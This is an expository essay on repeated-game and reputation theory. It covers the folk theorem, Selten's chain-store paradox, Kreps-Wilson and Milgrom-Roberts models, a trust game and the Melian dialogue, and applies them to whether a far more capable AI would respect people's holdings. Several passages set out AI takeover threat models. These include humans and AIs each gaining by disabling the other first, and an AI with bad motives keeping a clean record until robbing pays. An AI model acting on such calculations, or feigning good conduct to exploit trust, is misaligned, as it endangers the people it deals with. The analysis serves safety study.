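# Reputation and repeated-game incentives for a powerful AI to respect weaker parties' holdings

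## The question, and how repeated play can restrain a strong party

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and each can respond to what the others did before. Game theorists use repeated games to explain how people, firms and states keep to arrangements that no court enforces. For example, a party that could seize what its neighbours own may still leave them alone because it will meet them again or because others are watching. Writers on AI safety have asked whether the same incentive would keep AI systems far more capable than people from seizing what people own.

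A party's *holdings* are whatever it controls and wants to keep, such as land, money, machines, computing power, or its own body. The *strong party* can take the *weak party's* holdings in a single encounter, and the weak party cannot stop it. *Observers* are parties outside the encounter who see what the strong party does and may act on it later.

### One encounter, then many

Suppose a strong party and a weak party meet only once. The strong party can honour the weak party's holdings and trade a little, for a payoff of 3, or take them, for a payoff of 10. Nothing later depends on the choice, so a strong party that cares only about its own payoff will take the holdings.

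Game theorists call this single encounter the *stage game*. If the players repeat it, the other players can base their later conduct on what the strong party has done. The simplest way to do so is a *trigger strategy*, in which players cooperate until someone takes another's holdings, then punish. They might punish by refusing to trade, hiding goods or forming an alliance.

The strong party earns c in each round in which it honours and g in the round in which it takes. After it has taken and the others have responded, it earns its *punishment payoff*, d, in each round. The *discount factor* δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 is worth 8 now if it comes in the next round and 6.4 if it comes in the round after that.

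Honouring for ever is then worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

and taking now, with punishment ever after, is worth

g + δd + δ²d + … = g + δd / (1 − δ).

Honouring is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ (1 − δ)g + δd, and rearranging gives the basic condition:

δ ≥ (g − c) / (g − d).

Ali (2011) states the same comparison for any stage game in his graduate lecture notes, *Notes for Economics 200c*. The payoff from cooperating must exceed the sum of the best one-round gain, weighted by 1 − δ, and the punishment payoff, weighted by δ.

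With c = 3, g = 10 and d = 1, the threshold for δ is 7/9, or about 0.78. If the strong party takes, it gains 7 once and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.8, honouring is worth 15 and taking is worth 14, so the strong party holds back. At δ = 0.7, it takes the holdings, because taking is worth a little over 12 and honouring only 10.

As Ali points out, δ can stand for the chance that the game goes on to another round, as well as for patience. A perfectly patient strong party that sees a 2-in-9 chance that each round is the last is in the same position as an impatient one with δ = 7/9. It expects to play four and a half rounds in all, just enough to make honouring worthwhile. A strong party that expects to soon outgrow its neighbours has a low δ in this sense, however much it cares about the distant future.

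The condition is very sensitive to d. Keeping c at 3 and g at 10:

| Punishment payoff d | Lowest δ at which honouring pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 2.9 | 0.99 |
| 3 | none below 1 |

In the last row, the strong party earns as much per round after taking as it did by honouring. It gains the extra 7 and loses nothing afterwards, so no level of patience below 1 will restrain it. This could happen if it had learned to do for itself what the others used to do for it, or if the holdings it took were enough to replace them. Once d rises above c, patience makes taking more attractive. At d = 4, taking brings a one-off gain of 7 and a further gain of 1 in every later round, and a more patient party values those later gains more. A powerful AI's far-sightedness is therefore not reassuring by itself.

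### Who would carry out the punishment?

Robert Aumann's Nobel lecture in economics, *War and Peace* (2005), shows where d comes from with a small example in which the other party's responses are moves in the game. Rowena can divide evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and he gets 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to acquiesce or to punish, and if he punishes, both get nothing. In a single play, Rowena divides greedily and Colin acquiesces, since 1 is better than 0. In the repeated game, Colin can threaten to punish for ever after the first greedy division. Here c = 10, g = 100 and d = 0, so the threshold is 90/100. As Aumann put it, if a dollar in a year's time is worth less than 90 cents today, Rowena divides greedily despite the threat.

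Aumann acknowledged a weakness in the threat. Once Rowena has been greedy, Colin loses 1 in every round by punishing her, so he would do better to give in. If Rowena foresees this, she has no reason to hold back. Game theorists therefore distinguish between a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which meets that test after every possible history. This includes histories in which someone has already been greedy, so the players would carry out their threats.

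Punishers need a reason to punish, and the usual one is that they will be punished if they don't. In Aumann's sketch, Colin punishes Rowena only until her greed has stopped being profitable. If he doesn't punish her, she punishes him by dividing greedily. Aumann compared this to a driver stopped for speeding, who doesn't offer a bribe for fear that the policeman will report it. The policeman would refuse a bribe for fear that the driver would report him.

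If players discount the future, a chain of ever-longer punishments can break down because distant rounds count for too little. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, found a simpler scheme for two players. After any breach, each player keeps the other's best possible payoff as low as it can for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original arrangement. If either player deviates during the punishment, it starts over.

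The game "Destroy the World" in Ali's notes shows how patient the weaker party must be for its threat to be credible. Ann and Bob get 5 each if Ann behaves. If she grabs, she gets 6 and he gets 2. Bob can also wreck everything, which leaves Ann with 0 and Bob with −10. Under Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme, one round of wrecking is enough to deter Ann if her δ is at least 0.2, because she would gain 1 now and lose 5 in the next round. Wrecking gives Bob −10 instead of the 2 he would get by giving in, a loss of 12 in the current round. In return, he gets 5 in the next round instead of another −10, a gain of 15. He will therefore carry out the threat only if his δ is at least 12/15, or 0.8. A weak party that can't wait for later gains has no credible threat of this kind, even against a strong party that a credible threat would easily deter.

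Observers can take over the job of punishing the strong party. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to reward those who help punish, leaving them slightly better off than they would otherwise have been. This requires that the players' payoffs can vary separately. Their counterexample is a game in which three players always receive the same payoff, which is 1 if all three make matching choices and 0 otherwise. Any two of them could hold the third to 0, but only by holding themselves to 0 as well, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives anyone an average below 1/4. Real observers' payoffs are rarely tied together so completely, but an observer who has invested in the strong party or depends on its custom would share some of the harm from a boycott.

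### The folk theorem

How much can repetition achieve in general? The answer depends on how hard the others are able to push. A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff that all the other players together can hold that player to when it responds as well as it can. If u is player i's payoff, a is i's own action and b stands for the actions of everyone else, then

mᵢ = min over b of [ max over a of u(a, b) ].

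Rowena's minmax payoff is 0, because Colin can cancel every division. Colin's is 1, because the worst Rowena can do to him is divide greedily while he acquiesces. The punishment payoff d cannot stay below the minmax payoff for long, but it may be well above it, because d depends on what the others actually do, while the minmax payoff assumes that all of them join in and do their worst.

The *folk theorem* takes its name from having circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. It holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minmax payoff. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved, let V be the set of payoff combinations that the players can reach in the stage game, including averages over several outcomes. Take any v in V with

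vᵢ > mᵢ for every player i.

Then there is some δ* below 1 such that, for every δ between δ* and 1, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player i earns vᵢ on average. This always holds for two players, and it holds for three or more if their payoffs can vary independently. The three players with identical payoffs violate that condition.

The theorem assumes that players see one another's past actions and that there is no known last round. If everyone knows which round is last, the strong party takes the weaker party's holdings in that round, because no later round remains in which it could be punished. The others expect this whatever happens earlier, so the strong party gains nothing from restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other,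 whatever the other does. If the game is repeated with a known end, the only equilibrium is mutual betrayal in every round. Stopping this unravelling requires some doubt about what kind of player one is facing, which is the idea behind the chain-store models of 1982.

The theorem offers the weak only limited reassurance, because it proves that respect for their holdings can be an equilibrium but that a great many other arrangements can be too. In Aumann's game, suppose Rowena divides greedily in nine rounds out of ten and evenly in the tenth. She averages 91 and Colin 1.9. Both averages are above the minmax payoffs, so with enough patience this is also an equilibrium, and Colin would be punished for resisting it. Greedy division in every round, with Colin always acquiescing, is an equilibrium at any level of patience.

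Ali notes that people outside the field often find this troubling, since it seems to let anything be an equilibrium. He replies that real dealings are repeated, and that a model deserves little trust if it reaches a single prediction by ignoring this. He recommends principled ways of choosing among equilibria, such as picking efficient ones, simple ones, or ones the players would not want to renegotiate. The advice is sensible, but efficiency does little to protect Colin. Both the even and the greedy division are efficient, because neither player can gain without the other losing, and picking the largest total would mean choosing the greedy division, at 101 against 20. Respect for the weak will win out only if something else makes it the arrangement that everyone expects. Thomas Schelling called such an arrangement a *focal point*, meaning that people settle on it because each expects the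 others to.

The last row of the table also shows the other limit. The folk theorem covers only outcomes that give the strong party more than its minmax payoff. If that party can secure 3 per round whatever anyone does, the theorem does not cover an arrangement in which it respects the weaker parties' holdings and earns 3. Better memories or firmer resolve among the others would not help, because they have nothing left to withhold that would push its payoff below 3.

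### How the question came to be asked about AI

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009 on the blog Overcoming Bias, writing that people should care more about sharing a law with future robots than about giving them the right values. He compared humans in an age of vastly more capable machines to retirees choosing a country. Like retirees, humans would have few skills to sell and would need a place that keeps theft in check. Hanson thought their best hope was that the robots would use the same law with humans as among themselves.

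In Salib and Goldstein's model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), humans and advanced AIs with conflicting goals start out in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other first. A general promise not to attack would not solve this, because if one side broke it, the other would be unable to enforce it. In the terms used above, a successful attack ends the game, so there is no later round in which to punish the attacker.

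Writers have taken three views on the question. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that secure property is a focal point that protects everyone, including people who no longer produce anything, because any AI that helped dispossess them would have reason to fear being next. Salib and Goldstein argue that many small, enforceable trades can make peace worth more than attack, as long as humans have something AIs want to buy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that strong AIs could respect one another's holdings without respecting those of humans.

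## The chain-store model: why a watched monopolist fights

The folk theorem requires a game with no known last round, but many real dealings have a known end. In those, the unravelling argument seems to rule out any role for reputation, however many people are watching. The standard example is the game in the economist Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published as a journal article in 1978.

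### Selten's game

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one enters, the chain can share the market peacefully or start a price war that hurts them both. Everyone sees every earlier move. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives Selten's payoffs for each town:

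| What happens in the town | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain wants the largest total payoff over all 20 towns. Sharing every market would earn it 40, or 2 per town. It earns nothing in a town where it fights a price war but 5 where the competitor stays out, so fighting early looks worthwhile. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagines a chain that fights the first seven entrants and so deters the next nine. It has then earned 45, with four towns left.

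Backward induction leads to a different answer. In town 20, the chain has no later competitor to deter. If the competitor enters, the chain gets 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so it shares. The competitor foresees this and enters, because it gets 2 when the chain shares and only 1 by staying out. This holds even if the chain fought in all 19 previous towns.

Fighting in town 19 would make sense only if it kept the last competitor out. That competitor will enter anyway, so the chain again chooses between 2 for sharing and 0 for fighting. It shares, and competitor 19 therefore enters too. Fighting in town 18 can't change what happens in towns 19 and 20, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town back to town 1, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

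The argument works just as well for a thousand towns. It doesn't help the chain that all the later competitors are watching, since they already know what it will do. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even after a long run of price wars, the next entrant would still be certain that the chain will share the market.

Selten did not believe that a sensible person would play this way. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote his remark that in the chain's place he would try to deter entry, and he had the impression that most people would do the same. Mathematically trained people accepted the logic, he wrote, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". This was an informal poll, and laboratory tests of the game are better evidence. The result is called a paradox because people who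 accept every step of the induction would still ignore its conclusion, not because the induction contains a contradiction.

Selten attributed this to the limits of human reasoning. Rosenthal thought instead that the induction requires too much certainty about other people's moves. If competitor 20 sees some chance of a price war, it expects to gain less by entering and may stay out, which gives the chain something to gain from fighting in town 19. Competitor 19, knowing this, has more reason to fear a fight than competitor 20 had. If players consider mistakes with large losses less likely than mistakes with small ones, these doubts compound with each step back from the last town, and most of the early competitors stay out.

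### A small doubt about the monopolist

Rosenthal left the size of the doubts to each player's judgement. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, derived the entrants' fears from the single assumption that they are slightly unsure what kind of monopolist they face. An *ordinary type* does whatever benefits it most. A *committed type* always acts the same way whatever the consequences, and here it always fights, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. A player's *reputation* is what observers believe about its hidden type, based on its past actions.

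The monopolist knows its own type. The entrants start with a probability p that it is the committed type, and they see every move. The payoffs in each market are:

| What happens in the market | Entrant | Ordinary monopolist | Committed monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Entrant enters, monopolist gives in | b | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

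Here a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. The monopolist adds up its payoffs over all the markets, for now without discounting. Kreps and Wilson number the entrants backwards, so entrant 1 is the last and entrant n is followed by n − 1 others.

If an entrant expects a fight with probability F, entering is worth

(1 − F)b + F(b − 1) = b − F.

An entrant therefore stays out when F is greater than b. In the last market, only the committed type would fight, so F equals p and entrant 1 stays out if p is greater than b.

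In the market before that, an ordinary monopolist still faces one later entrant. If p is above b, fighting preserves its reputation and keeps entrant 1 out. The monopolist loses 1 by fighting and gains a as a result, so it is certain to fight, and entrant 2 stays out.

If p is below b, neither certain fighting nor certain surrender can be an equilibrium. Suppose the ordinary type always fought. A fight would then be no evidence of commitment, entrant 1 would enter anyway, and the monopolist would have lost 1 for nothing. Suppose instead that it never fought. Then a fight would prove commitment and scare entrant 1 away, so the ordinary type would gain by fighting after all. It has to fight with some probability f in between, such that a fight leaves entrant 1 exactly undecided. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, this means

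p / [p + (1 − p)f] = b.

The expression in square brackets is the overall chance of a fight, so F = p/b. Entrant 2 stays out when p/b is greater than b, that is, when p is greater than b².

The same reasoning applies one market earlier. A fight must now raise the belief to b², the level at which entrant 2 is undecided, so the overall chance of a fight is p/b² and entrant 3 stays out when p is greater than b³. In general,

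entrant n stays out when p > bⁿ,

where p is the entrants' current belief. Since b is below 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, and a tiny suspicion is enough to deter an entrant who has many others behind it.

The belief changes only when someone enters. If the monopolist gives in, the belief falls to 0 for good, because a committed type would never have given in. Selten's induction then applies, and all the remaining entrants come in. If the monopolist fights entrant n, the belief rises to bⁿ⁻¹, unless it was already at least that high. In that case it stays the same, because both types would have fought and the entrants learn nothing.

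An entrant who is indifferent between entering and staying out stays out with probability 1/a. This makes the ordinary monopolist willing to randomise, because fighting lowers its payoff by 1 now and brings an expected later gain of a × 1/a, which is also 1.

### Twenty markets

Kreps and Wilson's example has p = 0.1 and b = 0.5. The powers of b are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so p first exceeds bⁿ at n = 4. With 20 markets, the 17 entrants numbered 20 down to 4 stay out. The table lists the markets in the order of play.

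| Market | n | Belief in the committed type | Chance of a fight after entry | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 20 to 5 | 0.1 | 1 | stays out |
| 17 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | stays out |
| 18 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | enters |
| 19, after a fight in 18 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 20, after fights in 18 and 19 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undecided |

In market 18, an ordinary monopolist fights with probability 1/3. If it gives in, the last two entrants come in and it shares with both. If it fights, the belief rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If the next entrant then stays away, the belief remains at 0.25, which is too low to deter the last one.

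The ordinary monopolist can expect a total of 17a, compared with nothing in Selten's version, without having to fight a price war in any of the first 17 markets. Its threat to fight is credible because it would lose far more by giving in early than by fighting. To an outsider, the industry would look quiet. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that predation may seldom happen even where the fear of it keeps everyone out.

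The number of markets left open to entry does not depend on the total number of markets. With b at 0.5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of commitment, all but the last nine entrants stay out. With a one-in-a-million chance, all but the last 19 stay out, so in a game of a thousand markets the monopolist faces no entry in the first 981. As the game gets longer, the ordinary monopolist's average payoff per market approaches a for any p above 0, however small, but it is 0 if p is 0.

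The result is more sensitive to b, which is high when entrants gain much if the monopolist tolerates them and lose little if it fights. At b = 0.9 and p = 0.1, entrants stay out only when at least 22 markets remain, counting their own, so in a game of 20 markets the first entrant would enter. A reputation for fighting is valuable when many future entrants are watching, but deterrence requires more of them when each has less to fear from a fight.

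The equilibrium also depends on how entrants interpret a fight. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two markets, b = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3. The first entrant enters and both types of monopolist yield, because the last entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness and lower its probability that the monopolist is committed to fighting from 2/3 to 1/4. Bayes' rule allows this belief because a fight has zero probability in that equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by assuming that a fight never makes a monopolist look less committed. Under that assumption, the pattern of play above is the only one, except in borderline cases where p exactly equals a power of b. The assumption suits price wars well enough, but it is a claim about observers' psychology and does not follow from rationality alone.

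### Doubt about rules, and doubt about other people's doubts

Milgrom and Roberts, working independently, assumed that the established firm would definitely lose by fighting in any single market. Their entrants suspect instead that it might be following a simple rule. They think it probably weighs up each case, but see a small chance that it always fights and another small chance that it always shares. The firm might follow such a rule, for example, because it bound itself in advance, because it is playing a larger game that the entrants can't see, or because its managers decide as a group and don't behave like a single calculating person.

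In this model, the cost of a price war varies from firm to firm, and only the firm itself knows its cost. A calculating firm fights in a market if its cost is below that market's cutoff, which is higher when more markets lie ahead. Later entrants learn from each fight that the firm either follows a rule of always fighting or has a cost below every cutoff so far. If the firm shares a market even once, everyone knows that it is not bound to fight, and all later entrants come in.

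With a known last market and a little doubt about the firm's type, this equilibrium is unique, and Milgrom and Roberts proved this without Kreps and Wilson's extra assumption about beliefs. When they instead gave the firm an endless series of markets and removed all doubt about its type, they found infinitely many equilibria, including one in which it always fights and one in which it never does. The folk theorem produces the same multiplicity.

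Milgrom and Roberts also proved that a reputation is worth more when the horizon is longer and the discount factor δ is higher. A more patient firm is readier to fight, which makes entrants warier and raises the return on fighting further. If no entrant would enter a market where it expected a price war, and many markets lie ahead, one early fight has an immediate cost but secures an extra profit of 1 in every later market. The firm fights if that cost is less than the discounted value of those profits, δ / (1 − δ), which is 1 at δ = 0.5 and 9 at δ = 0.9. In Kreps and Wilson's model, where a fight costs 1 and a monopoly brings a, the corresponding condition is δ > 1/(a + 1). Below that level, an ordinary monopolist gives in to the first entrant, and entrants stay out only if their prior is above b.

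Milgrom and Roberts calculated a limit on how many times a firm would have to fight before people believed it would always fight. The limit applies when entrants can earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as they would by sharing the market. If the prior chance that the firm follows an always-fight rule is one in a thousand, a firm that fights every time will face at most 4 entrants. The limit is 9 for a chance of one in a million and 14 for one in a billion, no matter how many markets there are.

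Even this much doubt about the firm itself is unnecessary. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with three equally likely situations, A, B and C, and two entrants. In A, the firm fights automatically. In B and C, fighting costs it 0.2, a monopoly brings it 1 and sharing the market brings it 0. The first entrant always knows which situation holds. The firm can't tell B from C, and the second entrant can't tell A from B.

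Suppose the truth is C. Both entrants then know that the firm does not fight automatically. But the firm thinks B is equally likely. If B were true, a fight would leave the second entrant unsure whether it was facing A, and too wary to enter. Fighting the first entrant is therefore worth −0.2 + ½ × 1 = 0.3 to the firm, so it would fight, and the first entrant stays out. Selten's induction requires everyone to know that the monopolist is ordinary, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end, and few real strong parties are that transparent.

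*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) extended the idea beyond price wars to any long-lived player who meets a series of one-time opponents. Such a player has a fixed action it would most like to commit to. If the opponents give some positive probability to a type that always takes that action, then in any Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much as if it had made the commitment. The result needs adjusting when opponents move first, because they may then be unable to tell some of the player's strategies apart. For example, an entrant who stays away never finds out whether the monopolist would have fought.

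All these results depend on which committed types people consider possible. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain any behaviour by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough. The theorist has to pick that doubt, and they wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". A strong party has reason to fight when people suspect it of being a fighter, and the same mathematics could give it reason to honour other people's holdings if they suspected it of being unshakeably honest about them. The models explain why a strong party would live up to a reputation, but the theorist has to assume what the reputation is for.

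### When the other side has a reputation too

So far only the monopolist has had private information. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, it faces the same entrant repeatedly, and this entrant may also be a committed type. A committed entrant has a b greater than 1, so it does better by entering than by staying out, even if the monopolist fights every time. The monopolist initially assigns probability q to facing such an entrant.

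If both are in fact ordinary, each loses money while the fight lasts and wants the other to give in first. If the entrant withdraws, it shows that it is ordinary, and the monopolist then keeps the market to itself until the end. If the monopolist gives in, it has to share the market from then on. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*.

Kreps and Wilson solved a version in which time runs continuously. Suppose that a length of time t remains. Fighting on costs the monopolist 1 per unit of time, and if the entrant withdraws, the monopolist gains at. It is willing to continue only if the entrant's chance of withdrawing, per unit of time, is 1/(at). The entrant loses 1 − b per unit of time and stands to gain bt, so the monopolist must give in at the rate (1 − b)/(bt). At those rates, neither ordinary type cares whether it holds out a moment longer or gives in now. Each moment of continued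 fighting makes both of them look more committed, and the two beliefs rise together along the curve

p = q^[a(1 − b)/b].

If the initial beliefs are not on this curve, one side may give in at the very start. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.5, which makes the curve p = q², and both priors are 0.1. The entrant would need a reputation of about 0.32 to balance the monopolist's 0.1, so it withdraws immediately with an overall probability of about 0.68. Because some ordinary entrants drop out this way, an entrant that does come in has the required reputation. The ordinary monopolist can expect 68% of a full monopoly's profit, and the ordinary entrant can expect nothing. If the war does begin, every ordinary player has given in by nine-tenths of the way through the period, and only two committed types are still fighting after that.

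The monopolist has the advantage in this example because it stands to win 2 for every 1 it spends, while the entrant wins only as much as it spends. If b were 2/3, both would win 2 for every 1 spent. The curve would then be p = q, and only the side with the weaker reputation might give in at the start. Milgrom and Roberts thought this model came close to describing the coffee price wars between Procter & Gamble's Folger's brand and Maxwell House in the eastern United States. They suggested those wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City.

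A weaker party can therefore defend itself by seeming willing to resist whatever the losses, but only if it expects to benefit from that reputation later. Kreps and Wilson also considered a series of entrants who are all of the same type and each play only once. An ordinary first entrant then nearly always stays out, because it would bear the whole loss from a fight while later entrants would benefit from its having looked committed.

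### Commitments that observers may misread

Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a committed type might be a firm that had bound itself in advance, for instance by a contract that rewards its managers for fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational monopolist would choose to do that. In their model, the monopolist has a small chance of being able to bind itself at the outset to a complete plan for every market. The entrants see the plan, but with a small probability of error. The rest of the model follows Kreps and Wilson, and the entrants still see every fight accurately. Yet the only equilibrium is Selten's original one, in which every entrant enters and the monopolist never fights.

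Suppose first that a monopolist able to bind itself plans to fight in some markets, the last of which is market k, and that entrants can't see the plan. Nobody fights after market k, so all the later entrants come in. An ordinary monopolist would therefore have nothing left to protect in market k and would give in there. In the earlier markets it would copy the plan exactly to try to keep entrant k away. Entrant k then can't tell the two types apart. It still believes that the chance of a fight is only the small prior p, which is below b, so it enters. Binding itself to fight in market k would bring the monopolist a loss and no gain, so it would leave that fight out of the plan. Since this is true of whichever market comes last, the plan can't include any fights.

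Adopting a tougher plan doesn't deter entrants, even if they can observe the plan almost accurately. Any plan can produce any signal by mistake, so entrants who expect a certain plan dismiss signs of a different one as errors. Since a tougher plan wouldn't change their minds, the monopolist has no reason to adopt one. An ordinary monopolist would also announce the same plan, so the announcement doesn't reveal the monopolist's type either.

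An arbitrarily small error is enough to cause this collapse, but the result has limits. Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow randomised plans, and they acknowledge that in a related game without hidden types, one equilibrium with randomised commitments preserves the value of commitment. More importantly, their result concerns commitments that someone chooses for their effect. If a few monopolists simply are fighters, by temperament or because of an old decision they can't revisit, Kreps and Wilson's argument still works. For an AI, the corresponding difference is between a disposition fixed by training and a policy the system adopts to impress observers.

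Accurate information about a player's type can also weaken reputation. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds a public signal that partly reveals the monopolist's type in every period, whether or not anyone enters. These signals erode any reputation an ordinary monopolist builds, so the monopolist has less reason to build one. Some entrants may come in early even when the horizon is extremely long and the monopolist is very patient, although in other cases the incentive to build a reputation remains strong enough to deter entry.

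Reputation can also wear out when observers see the player's actions only imperfectly. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) cites a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that opponents eventually learn the player's type and its reputation disappears, although a patient player still gains from that reputation when its payoffs are counted from the start. Reputation can last in models where the player's type changes from time to time, so that opponents never finish learning it, or where opponents have short memories.

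## When observers reward restraint and when they reward harshness

The chain store earns its reputation by attacking entrants, and others stay out because they fear it. The same reasoning could lead a strong party to rob one neighbour as a warning to the others, so the model alone doesn't explain why a strong party would respect what weaker parties own. Kreps and Wilson observed that players may want a reputation for being "tough" or "benevolent", but their two models deal only with toughness.

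A strong party generally benefits from a reputation for harshness when it wants observers to stay away or submit, and from a reputation for restraint when it wants them to invest, trade or leave assets where it could seize them. A monopolist makes the most money when other firms keep out of its markets, and a record of price wars keeps them out. A bank needs people to deposit their savings, which they will do only if they expect to get them back. A powerful AI that only wanted people to keep out of its way would be in the monopolist's position.

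### Two audiences at Melos

Some observers of a strong party may reward restraint while others reward harshness, so the same act can help it with some and hurt it with others. In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to the island of Melos. The Melians were Spartan colonists who had stayed neutral until Athenian raids made them hostile. The historian Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue. In it, the Athenians refuse to discuss justice, so the two sides argue about interests, and much of the argument is about reputation.

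The Melians offered to be friends with Athens and take neither side. The Athenians replied that "your hostility cannot so much hurt us as your friendship", because their subjects would see it as a sign of weakness. They said their subjects believed that states stayed independent only by being strong, and that Athens left those states alone out of fear. They added that sparing a small island would make a naval power look especially weak.

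The Melians answered that other neutrals would see the attack, conclude that their own turn would come, and become enemies of Athens. The Athenians were not worried about mainland neutrals, who felt free and would be slow to take precautions. They were more afraid of independent islanders and subjects who already resented their rule.

Each side described a reputational effect that could well have been real, but they disagreed about which observers mattered more and what those observers would infer. Anyone modeling reputation has to assume answers to both questions. The Melians also expected Sparta to rescue them, because its other friends would stop trusting it if it abandoned its own colonists. The Athenians doubted that Sparta would cross a sea that Athens controlled, and no rescue came. After a siege, the Melians surrendered, and the Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women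 and children as slaves and settled 500 colonists on the island. Thucydides composed his speeches, so the dialogue is better evidence of how Greeks of his time could reason about reputation than of what moved the Athenians.

### A trust game

To model a reputation for restraint, we can reverse what the strong party wants. Suppose 20 weak parties decide in turn whether to expose their holdings to it, for instance by investing with it or storing goods on its land. Everyone sees what happened to those who went before. The payoffs come from a game in a survey by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), *Reputations in Repeated Games*, where a customer decides whether to buy from a firm that may then deliver good or bad work:

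| What happens | Weak party | Ordinary strong party |
|---|---|---|
| Weak party withholds its holdings | 0 | 0 |
| Weak party exposes them, strong party honours | 1 | 1 |
| Weak party exposes them, strong party takes | −1 | 2 |

If everyone knows that the strong party is an ordinary type, Selten's induction applies, so nobody exposes anything and all of them earn 0.

Now suppose the weak parties think there is a probability p = 0.1 that they face a committed type that always honours. A weak party that expects the strong party to honour with probability H gains

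H − (1 − H) = 2H − 1

by exposing its holdings, so it does so when H is above 1/2. An entrant in the chain-store game with b = 0.5 stays out when the chance of a fight is above 1/2, so Kreps and Wilson's derivation carries over with honouring in place of fighting. The weak party that has n − 1 others behind it exposes its holdings when p > (1/2)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, this holds for n = 4 and above.

| Round | n | Belief in the committed type | Chance that the strong party honours | Weak party's choice |
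|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 20 to 5 | 0.1 | 1 | exposes |
| 17 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | exposes |
| 18, if it honoured in 17 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 19, if it honoured in 18 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 20, if it honoured in 19 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undecided |

The ordinary type always honours the first 16 parties. If it robbed one of them, it would get 2, but every later party would withhold. In round 16, for example, it gets 1 for honouring and can then rob the next party for 2, for a total of 3. It begins to randomise in round 17, honouring that party with probability 7/9, the next with probability 3/7 and the one after with probability 1/3. It always robs the last party if that party exposes its holdings. Each undecided party exposes its holdings half the time, just enough to keep the ordinary type indifferent between honouring and taking. Once one of them withholds, all the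 later ones do too.

The ordinary type can expect a total of 18, compared with 0 if everyone knew what it was. It robs at most one of the 20 parties, and nearly half the time it robs none, because the last few become cautious before it tries.

The belief stays at 0.1 through the first 16 rounds because both types are certain to honour holdings in those rounds. The 17th party has seen 16 owners treated perfectly and still thinks there is a 90% chance that the strong party would rob it at the right moment. The clean record shows that the ordinary type had enough to gain from later rounds, but the 17th party could have worked that out beforehand. For the same reason, years of good conduct by an AI would reveal little about its motives if an AI with bad motives would have behaved just as well.

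With discounting, the ordinary type honours the early parties only if δ is at least 1/2, which is the basic condition δ ≥ (g − c)/(g − d) with g = 2, c = 1 and d = 0. Unequal holdings can also break the pattern, because a reputation that protects ordinary holdings may not protect an exceptionally valuable one. Suppose the tenth party owned something worth 15 to the strong party. Even if honouring that party convinced everyone for good, the ordinary type would gain at most 12, with 1 at once and up to 11 from the ten parties still to come, so it would take the 15. The tenth party would foresee this and keep its holdings out of reach.

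### What a patient player can be sure of

In the chain-store game and the trust game, observers consider only one convenient kind of commitment possible. Levine and Fudenberg proved that a sufficiently patient player earns nearly what its best commitment would bring, even if observers suspect many other kinds as well. This result applies whether the strong party wants observers to stay away, which makes fighting its best commitment, or to come closer, which makes honouring their trust the best.

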